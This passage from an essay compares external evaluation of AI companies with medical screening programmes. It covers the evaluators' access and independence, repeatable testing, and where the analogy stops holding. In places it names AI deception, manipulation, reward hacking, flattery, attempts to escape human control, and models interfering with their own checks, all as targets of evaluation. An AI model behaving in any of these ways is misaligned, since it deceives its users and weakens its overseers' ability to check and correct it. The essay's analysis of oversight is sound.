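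Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The review will examine how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without really doing the task). This resembles checking whether a screening programme's reference image set contains the right cases. A similar review in early 2025 might have revealed that OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

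*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the pilot gives them less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies provide the access and computing credit it needs. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) points out that the companies also choose their assessors. In London, by contrast,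 the researchers who compared eye-screening products invited the companies to take part.

Assessors also have to repeat the same measurement to find out whether a system is getting worse, because access alone doesn't show this. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses repeatable tests and expertise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step in this direction, since METR designed the exercise to recur periodically instead of waiting for a product release. But it still relies on expert judgement about whole companies, so it can't show a trend in an error rate as quarterly regrading can.

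The published aims of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce mostly concern dangerous or deceptive behaviour, so a fault like Claude's misrouted requests would probably fall outside their work. For now, it is mostly the AI companies themselves that measure the quality of ordinary answers.

### How far the medical comparison holds

One objection to the comparison with screening is that general-purpose AI oversight has no equivalent reference standard. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Describing such judgements in terms of sensitivity and specificity could make them sound much firmer than they are.

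Screening software also can't interfere with its own checks, whereas Apollo Research is looking for such interference in OpenAI's models. Screening errors are common enough to count, but an agent's disastrous errors might be much rarer. If they occurred once in a million tasks, reviewers would have to read about 3 million randomly chosen tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one. Finding none in a sample of 400 would provide almost no reassurance. For this kind of risk, aviation or computer security may be a better guide than medicine, since both put more effort into limiting the damage from unforeseen failures.

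The comparison with screening is more useful for ordinary declines in quality, such as the two from 2025. A company that had read about the Scottish mammograms and CAD4TB would have had good reasons to test each group of servers separately and to distrust approval ratings, even without a complete definition of a good answer.

The screening programmes' approach is most useful to organisations that give a general-purpose model one narrow job. For example, if a hospital uses a chatbot to pick out urgent messages from patients, doctors can later establish which messages were urgent. The hospital can therefore build a reference set, run each new version silently and have doctors read a random sample of the messages that the AI marked as routine. This avoids most of the difficulties with open-ended chatbots, but the supplier may still change the model or its servers without telling the hospital.
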